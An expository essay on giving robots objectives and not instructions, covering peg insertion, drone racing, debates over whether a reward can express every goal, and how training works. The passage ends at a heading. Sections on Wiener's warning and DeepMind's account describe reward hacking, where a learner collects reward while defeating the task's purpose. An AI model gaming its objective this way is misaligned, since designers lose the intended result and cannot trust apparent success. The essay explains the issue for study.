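# Giving robots an objective instead of instructions, and the unforeseen solutions they find

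## Instructions, demonstrations and objectives

Someone has to decide how a robot's movements will depend on what it senses. The traditional way is to write instructions, such as go to this position, close the gripper, and lower the arm ten millimetres. Another way is to record a person doing the task, which roboticists call a demonstration, and train the robot to copy it. In a third approach, reinforcement learning, engineers state only an objective, meaning what counts as success, and a learning program looks for a way to meet it by trial and error. The program can find methods that none of the designers had thought of. Some of these methods are better than anything the designers would have written, while others meet the objective as stated but fail to achieve what the designers intended.

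### One peg, one hole

Putting a peg into a hole is the standard exercise in robotic assembly. *Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly* (2023), a review of the field, treats the single peg as the dominant case. The task is harder than it looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives* (2020) points out that a small error in locating the hole, or in following the planned motion, can drive the peg into the surface beside it.

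An engineer can instruct a robot by writing out the steps. In *POMDP-Guided Active Force-Based Search for Robotic Insertion* (2024), the robot lowers the peg until it touches the surface, tilts it to work out where the hole is, moves it straight there and pushes it in. An older routine, spiral search, slides the peg over the surface in a widening spiral until it drops into the hole. To write either routine, the engineer must know which path to follow, how to recognise each stage of contact, and roughly where the hole is. Classical methods usually assume near-perfect alignment before insertion starts, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation for Learning Autonomous Peg-in-Hole Assembly in Space* (2024), so somebody also has to calibrate the equipment or add an alignment routine.

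If the peg then slips in the gripper, the robot carries on with the next step unless the engineer wrote a branch for slipping. The robot in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) used a scripted controller without force feedback for insertion, and its real-world runs failed most often at that step. Noise in the camera data misaligned the part, and the script had no force reading to correct it with. Engineers can write the missing branch. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025), the researchers trained the insertion policy but wrote the retry by hand. The robot backs the tool off towards a fixed position in front of the target and starts again. The researchers could write this retry because they had watched the robot fail and sorted the failures into three causes.

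Demonstrations require a different kind of knowledge. A person steers the arm through the insertion many times, and the recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what the person made it do. "You give the robot both the situation and the correct action," the roboticist Changliu Liu said in *Robot, Teach Thyself!*, published in Communications of the ACM. A learning program uses these pairs to build a policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The demonstrator doesn't have to explain how a good insertion feels but must be able to perform one, a requirement that Rudner and Toner (2021) identify in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as the method's built-in limit.

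A policy trained to copy recordings of smooth insertions has no example of what to do after a slip. The obvious remedy is to record recoveries too. *EgoRecovery* (2026) collected successful attempts at putting a brush into a cup and, separately, recoveries from failure, recording each kind with people and again with the robot.

Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) left the method open in *AlphaNIST*. Their simulated robot arm had to learn peg insertion and nineteen other assembly tasks. They expressed the objective as a reward, a number the learner receives during training: 1 when the part comes within a millimetre of its fully assembled position, and 0 until then. Researchers call a reward that arrives only on completion sparse. A small deduction discouraged large, fast or forceful movements but gave no information about the assembly's progress.

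Training consists of episodes, each a single attempt at the task. An episode begins from some arrangement of robot and parts and ends when the part is in place, time runs out, or an arm joint exceeds its speed or force limit. Twenty-five times a second, the policy receives the shapes and positions of the part, the hole and the arm, and outputs a target for each of the arm's seven joints and a command for the gripper. Early attempts mostly fail, but training makes behavior that earned more reward more likely in later attempts.

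All this happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings. NVIDIA's training course *Reinforcement Learning for Robots* lists several practical reasons: training physically would take many identical robots, somebody would have to reset each one after every attempt, and the erratic motions of early training could wreck expensive hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparison with some 64,000 simulated copies at once.

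The designers of such a system still need to know something about pegs, but they use that knowledge to set up the task and measure success, and leave the policy to learn the motions. Measuring success in this case means knowing the exact final position of every part. The designers also need a simulator with realistic shapes, friction and motor limits. Zhang and colleagues also prepared a large stock of starting arrangements, from a part lying loose on the table to a part already halfway in. These arrangements help because a policy that starts with the part halfway in can succeed by chance. But they come in no prescribed order, and the policy is not told which stage it is at.

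### The learner's aim as a formula

Zhang and colleagues train their policy to make a quantity *J* as large as possible. It takes two lines to write down:

$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}$$

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\rho,\,p}\left[G\right]$$

In the first line, the return, *G*, is the sum of the discounted rewards over one episode. *T* is the maximum number of decisions in an episode, and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward that follows decision *t*, counting from 0. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, so later rewards count for less.

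Returns differ from one episode to the next, so 𝔼 denotes their average, or expected value, over three sources of variation. The distribution ρ covers which task comes up and how the parts lie at the start. The term *p* represents the physics, giving the probability of each next state from the present state and the robot's action. The policy π<sub>θ</sub> is partly random during training, so the robot tries new actions. The policy is a neural network, θ stands for its adjustable numbers, and training changes θ to increase *J*.

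If the objective is only a success test and we ignore the small deduction for rough movement, an episode that succeeds at decision *k* has a return of γ<sup>k</sup>, and an episode that fails has a return of 0. *J* is then the chance of success, discounted for delay, with no terms for grips, tilts or spirals.

The same arithmetic applies when the peg slips. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, a clean insertion at decision 100, four seconds in, has a return of about 0.37. If the peg slips and the policy recovers it and finishes at decision 200, the return is about 0.13. If the policy never recovers it, the return is 0. Training therefore makes recovery more likely, even though nobody rewarded it separately, and also favors grips that don't slip.

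Similar behaviour has appeared on real hardware. In *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026), a robot fits steel reinforcing bars into slots on a rack. In about a fifth of its real insertions, the bar first hit the rack near the slots, and the robot backed it out and tried again until it went in. The researchers had not programmed the robot to retry, and their reward had no term for retrying. In some runs, though, the robot kept twisting the jammed bar, which turned in the gripper until the insertion could not be recovered. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulated and real contact.

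### Samuel's checkers and Wiener's warning

The idea predates its use in robots. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, complained that programmers had to specify every method in "minute and exact detail", and hoped that learning from experience would remove much of this labour. His program, which ran on an IBM 704, looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It adjusted the weights as it played, often against a second version of itself, and replaced features that contributed little with others from the list. In another version, Samuel fixed the features and weights himself after trying several sets of values on recorded games. He had been unable to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use.

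After eight or ten hours of machine time, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it, but this was a modest result. Decent amateurs found an early version "tricky but beatable", and Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even a much improved program could not outplay the masters.

Samuel did not let the program change the scoring term for being ahead in pieces. He wrote that the sign of this term was in effect one of the instructions that defined the task. If the sign is reversed, the same learning procedure produces a better and better player of give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. He also found that the program needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually leads to a win, so a program that scores all wins alike can keep moving forever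 without finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by slightly lowering a position's score for each move of delay. In the formula above, γ serves the same purpose.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a more troubling implication in the checkers programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that these programs beat the people who wrote them and used tactics that could be "quite unforeseen", contrary to the common belief that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. He then imagined the same technique in charge of a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points even if the country did not survive. Similarly, a bottle factory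 set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy.

Wiener concluded that whoever starts a machine must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not a "colorful imitation of it". His warning concerns machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot intervene before the action is complete. One robot with a pegboard and a person at the stop button is far from that situation, but a training run that gets through thousands of episodes before anyone looks at the result is closer to it.

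In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done since. This may be a fair verdict on the first two decades, but it doesn't address the logic of Wiener's warning, which Samuel's own remark about give-away checkers illustrates as neatly as any of Wiener's examples.

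### What "unforeseen" means

Engineers often combine these approaches, which makes it harder to tell what a robot has discovered for itself. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), a physical robot inserting a peg starts with a policy that copies demonstrations and improves it by reinforcement learning. An attempt counts as a success only if the peg is fully inserted. Researchers who call the result of such training novel or emergent may mean any of three things.

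In the weakest sense, a solution is unforeseen if it was absent from the demonstrations. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot learned to insert a plug from a single, deliberately imperfect example of 99 steps, and ended up doing it in 54. The shorter path is not in the recording, but hardly anyone would be surprised by it, because people hope this kind of training will cut out wasted motion.

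The claim that nobody demonstrated a method is separate from the claim that nobody rewarded it as a step. The first can be checked by looking through the recordings of demonstrations, and the second by reading the reward. The AlphaNIST policy will pick up an eight-millimetre peg by the middle, drop it, and grasp it again near one end, which leaves enough of the shaft free to go all the way in. There were no demonstrations, and no part of the reward concerned where to hold a peg.

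The claim that the designers did not expect a method is about people, and it is much harder to establish. The bar-fitting robot's retry was neither programmed nor rewarded, but a designer could easily have predicted it. Other engineers had programmed their own insertion robot by hand to back out and try again, and earlier researchers on the bar-fitting task had recorded demonstrations of recovery. The term "unforeseen solution" is best kept for a method that the designers did not write, demonstrate, reward as a step or expect. The dropped peg certainly meets the first three conditions, but may not meet the fourth. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not specify such behaviours, which does not necessarily mean that the behaviours surprised them.

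Rudner and Toner distinguish what the designers want (the ideal specification) from what they write down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). For the peg, the ideal specification is presumably an undamaged part, properly seated, with nothing else on the board broken. The design specification is a distance under one millimetre. A method is unforeseen if the designers didn't expect it and undesirable if it departs from what they wanted, and it can be one without the other. For example, a script can do exactly what its author wrote and still jam a misaligned part.

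DeepMind (2020) makes much the same distinction. When the specification is correct, a learner's inventiveness yields something like Move 37, which startled experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The same inventiveness leads to reward hacking if the specification is faulty, and the learner collects the reward while defeating the purpose of the task. The DeepMind researchers add that solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell inventive ones from reward hacking. It is hard to see how they could, since an objective test would need the ideal specification in writing, and a designer who had that would have used it as the reward.

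## The case for stating only the objective

Much human skill is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. Almost anyone can see whether a shoelace is tied, but few people could describe the finger movements precisely enough for a robot to repeat them. Samuel had the same difficulty writing down the concepts that strong checkers players use. When success is easier to recognise than a method is to describe, that is a reason to state only the objective.

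*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends this to goals that people cannot define either. A person can supply the reward by approving or disapproving of results, which covers goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. Its hypothetical example is a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness, with somebody inspecting the kitchen now and then. Some robotics engineers also complain about having to specify methods. Deepak Pathak, co-founder of the robotics firm Skild AI, told Communications of the ACM that programming by hand takes enormous effort and that the resulting systems "tend to be fragile and unadaptable". He sells the alternative, which may bias his view.

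Recognising success is also easier than measuring it, and a learning program needs a measurement after every attempt. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat other researchers' complaint that it is hard to choose a numerical penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork on the floor. The argument from tacit skill is therefore strongest for tasks such as peg insertion, where a sensor or a simulator can check the result, and much weaker for tidying a kitchen.

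A written method also limits performance to what its author knew. A faster computer or a stronger motor may let the robot carry out the method more quickly, but won't lead it to a different one. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a general version of this argument based on seventy years of AI research. He observed that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that relies on search or learning and uses far more computation.

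Sutton's cases are chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, then Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should want programs that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". None of his cases is a robot. A chess program has the exact rules of its game, whereas a robot's simulator only approximates friction and contact. The speech and vision systems learned from large collections of data, so they are evidence for learning over handwritten rules but not much evidence for trial and error. Sutton's lesson also applies over periods somewhat longer than a typical research project. An engineer with a deadline may do well to take the short-term gain from writing instructions, especially on a task like peg insertion, where a good script may already work about as well as anyone needs.

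### Racing drones with and without a planned path

Engineers often split a hard task into stages, such as a planner that works out a path and a controller that follows it. This makes each stage simpler, but it rules out behaviour that needs both at once, such as abandoning the planned path because the battery voltage is dropping.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give an example of why good behaviour for the parts of a goal may not combine into good behaviour for the whole. One rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another wants the big piece and a small pink one. Each rat's best route curves towards its own small piece. Averaging the two routes might send a rat that wants all three pieces straight to the big one, past both small ones, so that rat has to plan for all three together.

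In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) tested the argument on racing drones, which must fly through a series of gates in order as fast as possible. They compared reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control, in which a computer calculates commands from an explicit mathematical model of the drone.

In the first form, trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at each moment. A controller tries to keep the drone to this timetable. Contouring control has a path but no timetable, so the drone flies as fast as it can while staying close to the path. Both use model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first command, and plans again from the drone's new position.

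The learned policy had neither path nor timetable. Its reward at each time step *k* was

$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-b\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

Here *g*<sub>k</sub> is the centre of the next gate, *p*<sub>k−1</sub> and *p*<sub>k</sub> are the drone's previous and present positions, and ω<sub>k</sub> is how fast its body is rotating. The first two terms give the distance gained towards the gate. The last term deducts a small amount for rotation, with *b* set to 0.01. The drone lost 10 points for a collision and earned 10 for finishing.

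Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone. They tested each in simulation from 50 random starting positions, with a delay of 40 milliseconds and random changes to thrust and drag. They repeated the trial in a more realistic simulation and flew a physical drone. Average lap times and success rates were as follows.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
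|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no lap time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | no lap time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method as long as the drone behaved roughly as its model predicted. But the planned trajectory used all the thrust the motors could give, leaving none to correct errors, and the physical drone crashed straight after launch. Earlier researchers had made the same method reliable by planning for less thrust than the drone had, which slowed the lap to 6.12 seconds. An expert could also tune contouring control at the track until it flew robustly, with a lap time of about 5.8 seconds.

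Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had won because it searches for solutions better or because it was given a better objective. They first trained a policy to track the planned flight. It tracked less accurately than model predictive control did, and both controllers failed in the realistic simulation. They then used one learning algorithm on two objectives, this time without varying the drone's physical properties during training. In the realistic simulation, the policy trained to track the planned flight failed, while the one trained on gate progress got through every gate. They concluded that learning had won because it "optimizes a better objective". Engineers had been giving conventional solvers a path to follow because those solvers need smooth objectives, and gate progress isn't smooth.

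This is good evidence, since each test changes one thing at a time. But the objective of the race is lap time, not gate progress. Song and colleagues considered lap time too sparse a reward to learn from, and they describe all three of their objectives as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for it. A reward with added rewards for progress is called a shaped reward. This one leaves the drone largely free to choose its route. If we ignore discounting and the deduction for rotation, and add up the rewards between one gate and the next, the intermediate distances cancel. The total is the distance to the gate at the start minus the distance left when the drone passes through, so a straight line and a wide detour earn the same amount. The detour is worse only because it takes longer, so discounting shrinks its rewards and the drone passes fewer gates before the episode ends.

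In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) tried gate progress with a planner that computes its moves in flight, which Song and colleagues had not done. Their controller makes thousands of random variations on its current plan, predicts the result of each with a model of the drone, and averages them, giving the most weight to those that score best. It then carries out the first command of the averaged plan and repeats the process. This method doesn't need a smooth objective, so it can pursue gate progress without a reference path or training.

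In simulation, Zhao and colleagues' sampling method flew three laps of a circular track in 7.47 seconds, against 7.65 for a conventional contouring controller, but it was slightly slower than that controller on the hardest of the three tracks. On a physical drone it took 6.56 seconds, close to a calculated optimum of 6.33. The conventional controller took 5.84, so the calculated optimum was not a strict limit for the real drone. Zhao and colleagues attribute their method's slower flight to the small onboard computer, which had time for only a quarter as many variations. Stating the objective directly is possible without any learning, but on present hardware it does not guarantee a faster lap.

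In June 2022 Song and colleagues also raced a policy, trained for ten minutes on a workstation, against three champion pilots, who had a week to practise. The policy beat all three. A more powerful drone than the one in the table reached 108 kilometres an hour. However, the policy received the drone's almost exact position from 36 cameras around the arena, and it reacted faster than a person can.

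*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that relied on a single onboard camera and motion sensors, with a small neural network sending commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it won a knockout tournament in which it raced three world-champion pilots. Its best time over two laps was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human time in the knockout results was 19.14. The results give no finishing time for any of the three pilots in their heats against the drone, or for the drone in the final, so staying in the air evidently mattered as much as speed.

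Bahnam and colleagues removed the planner and the low-level motor controller but kept seeing separate from flying. One network picks out the gates in the camera image, a separate program estimates the drone's position, and another network then flies the drone. *SkyDreamer* (2025) aimed to remove this boundary too, arguing that human-designed abstractions and shaped rewards can hold a system back. According to the paper, no earlier system that went directly from images to actions had combined champion-level flight with computing everything on board. The best-tested racing system still has separate stages, though fewer than before.

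Recent work suggests other reasons for learning's success. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a policy that achieved superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo. Its reward combined progress along the middle of the track with a penalty for hitting walls, which is essentially the objective of contouring control. This suggests that learning directly can help even when the objective is conventional. Planning time also matters. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), drones racing each other did better at moderate speeds when they planned for their rivals' reactions, but lost the advantage at high speeds because the planning took too long. A learned version of the planner, which did the slow calculation in advance, ran about 14 times faster and beat both kinds of planner.

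### Recovering from trouble and taking on new tasks

An engineer has to anticipate a problem to write a recovery routine for it, but a learner only has to encounter that problem, or a similar one, during training. The bar-fitting robot that backed out and tried again is a modest example, and the drones faced a harder test. During one of Song and colleagues' flights, an old battery caused a large drop in voltage, and therefore in thrust. The laps took longer, but the policy completed them all.

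Model predictive control also recovers from errors, since it replans from wherever the drone is. But a tracking controller that has fallen behind schedule aims for the point where the drone should be by now, which may be out of reach, and it can cut a corner or hit a gate on the way. Song and colleagues compared how positions in front of a gate score under the two objectives. Under tracking, a position scores highly if it is close to the planned one. Under gate progress, safe positions on the way to the gate score highly and those near the gate's edge score poorly, so a drone that has drifted off its usual line does not need to return to it.

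A robot can learn to recover from states nobody listed, provided they resemble those its designers included in training. Song and colleagues started their simulated drones all around the track, and later from positions that successful flights had passed through. Bahnam and colleagues varied most of their drone's physical constants by 40 per cent or more in training. During its fastest lap, some forces and motor speeds differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent, and the drone stayed stable. But nobody had given it a way to avoid other aircraft, and it came third in a race between four drones, despite flying more than twice as fast as the slowest. Even flying alone, the most reliable of their networks succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 43 attempts, with most of the failures due to hardware or work in progress.

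The last argument is that the same training program can be reused for many tasks if somebody changes the objective and the simulator, whereas a script for inserting pegs is little help with a drone. Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same method also worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

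However, usually only the training program carries over, not the policy. Zhao and colleagues object that learned racing policies are fitted to one track and need more training for another, while a model-based planner needs only the positions of the new gates. A few minutes of training may be acceptable for a drone, but a household robot that has to relearn its job when someone moves the furniture is less attractive.

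Adapting the training also takes skilled work. Bahnam and colleagues list six networks trained with different settings for a single track. Their reward has eight adjustable weights, some of which are set to zero for particular networks. Designers now spend part of the effort that once went into writing the method on adjusting the reward, which also puts their opinions into the robot. Abel and colleagues proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Designers therefore need to know a good deal about where the robot will work.

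### Whether a reward can express every goal

Silver and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the case in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence, and abilities such as perception, language and social understanding, can arise from maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about their location. Similarly, a robot that maximises the cleanliness of a kitchen would need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and persuade children to make less mess. The squirrel example illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it, and Go, the paper's main worked example, is a much simpler environment than a kitchen.

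In 2025 Silver and Sutton turned the idea into a research programme. Their essay *The Era of Experience* presents learning from experience as AI's next phase, according to Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025). Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long streams of interaction, with rewards based on measured effects in the world instead of people's prior judgements of what to do. People would still have to choose which effects to measure, but a robot cleaning a kitchen would be rewarded for what happens to the kitchen and not for how closely it copies a cleaner.

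Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, dismisses the hypothesis as a descendant of radical behaviourism and of economists' picture of people as seeking only to maximise gain. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents may maximise rewards, but deny that a single number is always enough to represent those rewards. Robots usually have several aims, and the usual way to combine them is to score each one, weight the scores and add them up. This can rule out a compromise whatever the weights are.

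Suppose a delivery robot can behave in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and care. If speed has weight *w* and care has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the compromise never wins, even if the owner would choose it. Vamplew and colleagues would keep the scores separate. This also helps if the owner's priorities change, since a robot that has received only the total has no information about which part of its behaviour served which aim.

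A designer could solve this problem by giving the robot the lower of the two scores as its reward at the end of each delivery, which would favour the compromise. But that reward would depend on everything that happened during the delivery, whereas the standard kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the present situation, the action and its immediate result. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks.

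A robot patrols two rooms in turn and can turn left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn opposite ways in the two rooms, in either order, but the robot observes only which room it is in. For left in the first room and right in the second to earn the highest possible return, left must be a best choice in the first room and right a best choice in the second. For the reverse to earn the same return, the opposite turns must also be best choices. Every combination is then optimal, including left in both rooms, which the owner wanted to exclude. No choice of rewards avoids this while the robot observes only the room. If it also observes its previous turn, the problem can be solved with a reward that depends on whether the two turns differ.

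Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in environments with only a few states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Random tasks may be stranger than those a customer would request. The researchers also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

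Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward is sufficient. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward can express it exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
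- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed, in equal proportion, with the same third one.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

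When the conditions hold, there is a value *u* for every history, such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* · *h* is the history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h*. The value of the whole is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Unlike the γ of the first section, this one may vary from step to step. The two-room patrol violates the fifth condition, because whether left is the right choice in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first.

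Some sensible goals also fail the conditions. Suppose a robot taxi must drive as fast as it can while keeping its average energy use to 10 units a trip. A fast trip uses 12 units and a slow one 8, so if all trips are alike, the taxi should drive slowly. But if half of its trips are unavoidable short runs that use 4 units, driving fast on the others gives an average of 8, which is within the limit, so it should drive fast. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed the preference, which violates independence. An owner who would not accept any increase in the risk of injury, however large the gain in speed, violates continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example, goals that involve values nobody can compare or trade against each other.

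These problems matter for a robot that works among people, though not for one that has to insert a peg or win a race, where everything the designer wants fits easily into one ordering. For the robot among people, stating only the objective can fail before training begins. Designers can often fix this by letting the robot remember more, keeping several rewards separate, or imposing a limit outside the reward.

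### What written methods still do better

Predictability is the strongest point in favour of conventional control. According to Song and colleagues, engineers like to separate planning from control partly because they can interpret what each part produces. They can inspect a planned path before the drone flies it and write limits on thrust or position into the calculation as constraints. An assessor certifying the drone can then check the model, the path and the controller separately. The learned racing policy, a network with two layers of 256 nodes each, produces no path to inspect, so the assessor has to rely far more on tests. Tests in simulation can mislead. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not properly reproduce errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

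But the guarantees of conventional control depend on the accuracy of its model, and they are weakest where learning has done best. For a racing drone, model predictive control must solve a nonconvex problem, which roughly means that the solver can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. Song and colleagues note that this makes it hard to prove the controller stable.

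Where engineers understand the physics well, a written controller also needs little data. They measure the machine's mass, thrust and drag, and need no training episodes. Learning from an objective in a simulator requires such measurements too. Song and colleagues had to measure their drone carefully, including the delay between command and response, before their ten minutes of training were of any use. Conventional control can also handle aggressive manoeuvres. *Race to Recovery* credits model-based methods with controlled drifting in full-sized cars, and *On Your Own* (2025) reports that racing controllers are still often built around model predictive techniques.

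Many working robots combine an objective with instructions. Song and colleagues' policy set the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate, and a conventional controller converted these into motor commands.

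## How training turns an objective into behaviour

The formula for *J* ranks policies but does not provide a way to find a good one. A policy network can have millions of adjustable numbers, too many to try every combination of values. Training therefore starts with a policy, usually a bad one, and improves it through many small changes.

### One cycle of training

The robot begins each cycle by acting partly at random. A typical policy outputs a spread of possible actions, and the program draws one from it. In an older method, the program usually takes the action with the best estimated result and occasionally takes a completely random one. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, note that designers can reduce the randomness as training goes on. Too much randomness does harm. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion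 in 15 Minutes*, found that a widely used limit on the spread sometimes made training unstable, so they set a tighter one.

The program then scores what happened, but the return of a whole episode is a poor guide to which action deserves the credit or the blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot fails only later, when the basket won't go into the machine, but the mistake was in the grasp.

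A common solution is to train a second network, the value function *V*, to predict the return from the present situation onwards. The program can then calculate the advantage of an action, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

$$A_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_{t+N-1}+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at decision *t*, and *N* is the number of decisions that pass before the program compares predictions. The formula leaves out discounting. Training adjusts the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The robot then resumes acting with the adjusted policy.

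Suppose a policy grips a peg by the middle in 90 per cent of its attempts and near one end in the other 10 per cent. The middle grip succeeds a fifth of the time, and the end grip three fifths of the time. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The end grip beats this average by 0.36 and the middle grip falls short of it by 0.04, so training makes the end grip more common. Once half the attempts use the end grip, the average has risen to 0.40. The middle grip still succeeds a fifth of the time, but it now falls short of the average by 0.20 instead of 0.04.

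Nothing in this program describes an end grip or explains why it works. The program produced the grip by random variation and selected it by its score. AlphaNIST's policy presumably came to drop its peg and grasp it again near one end in the same way. This process can select only behaviour that variation has produced, so if the policy had never gripped the peg near the end, no amount of training on its attempts would have favoured doing so.

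Simulation makes it easy to try many variations. Seo and colleagues run the cycle on thousands of simulated humanoids at once. Using one graphics card, they trained walking policies for two commercial robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes. For the harder task of following a recorded dance, they used 16,384 simulated robots and four cards. They shoved the simulated robots every few seconds and varied friction and mass so that the policies would still work on real robots, which differ from the simulated ones.

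Seo and colleagues also use algorithms that store old attempts and learn from them repeatedly. PPO, long the standard algorithm for training robots in simulation, learns from fresh attempts and then discards them. When the researchers shoved the robots every one to three seconds, PPO struggled, while the algorithms that reused old attempts still learned quickly.

### When success is rare

The cycle works only if some attempts score better than others. If every attempt earns 0, the value function learns to predict 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy has nothing to learn from. Training often starts this way when the reward is sparse.

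A simple calculation shows how bad it can get. If success requires *k* right choices in a row, and a random learner makes each one with chance *q*, then

$$P(\text{success})=q^k$$

When *q* is one half, a robot succeeds at a 10-choice task about once in 1,000 attempts, a 20-choice task about once in a million, and a 40-choice task about once in a trillion. With one attempt each per round, AlphaNIST's 64,000 or so simulated robots would produce a success on the 20-choice task about once every 16 rounds, which is workable. The 40-choice task would take them about 17 million rounds, and no plausible number of extra computers would make that workable.

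Starting some episodes near the goal shortens the chain of choices that the robot has to guess. Suppose that the designers place the robot four choices from the end of the 20-choice task. It succeeds once in 16 attempts, so 64,000 robots produce about 4,000 successes in the first round. If training raises the chance of getting each of these four choices right to 95 per cent, the designers can move the start back by another four. The robot has to guess only the four new choices, so its chance of success is 0.5<sup>4</sup> × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 20. If they continue in this way, the fifth and last stage, which covers all 20 choices, starts with a chance of 0.5<sup>4</sup> × 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about one in 36. The designers have replaced a one-in-a-million task with five stages, each of which starts with a chance of about one in 36 or better. AlphaNIST's varied starting arrangements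 work on the same principle but without a set schedule.

Real tasks are easier than this arithmetic implies, because many different actions may do equally well at a given moment and a robot can often recover from a wrong one. The chance of success still falls steeply as tasks get longer, and Ma and colleagues report that methods based on random actions struggle when tasks are very long or rewards very rare, because random actions aren't directed towards the goal.

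Some researchers therefore add a bonus for reaching situations the robot has seldom been in. Ma and colleagues object that a situation can be new without being useful, so the robot may seek out new situations and neglect its task. They instead add random noise to the reward and reduce it as training proceeds. In a small maze with a reward in only one corner, a learner given the noisy reward tried more varied moves than one given the plain reward, which kept repeating the same ones. The noise contains no information about where the reward is, and helps only by stopping the learner from settling on one behaviour too early.

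### The bicycle that rode in circles

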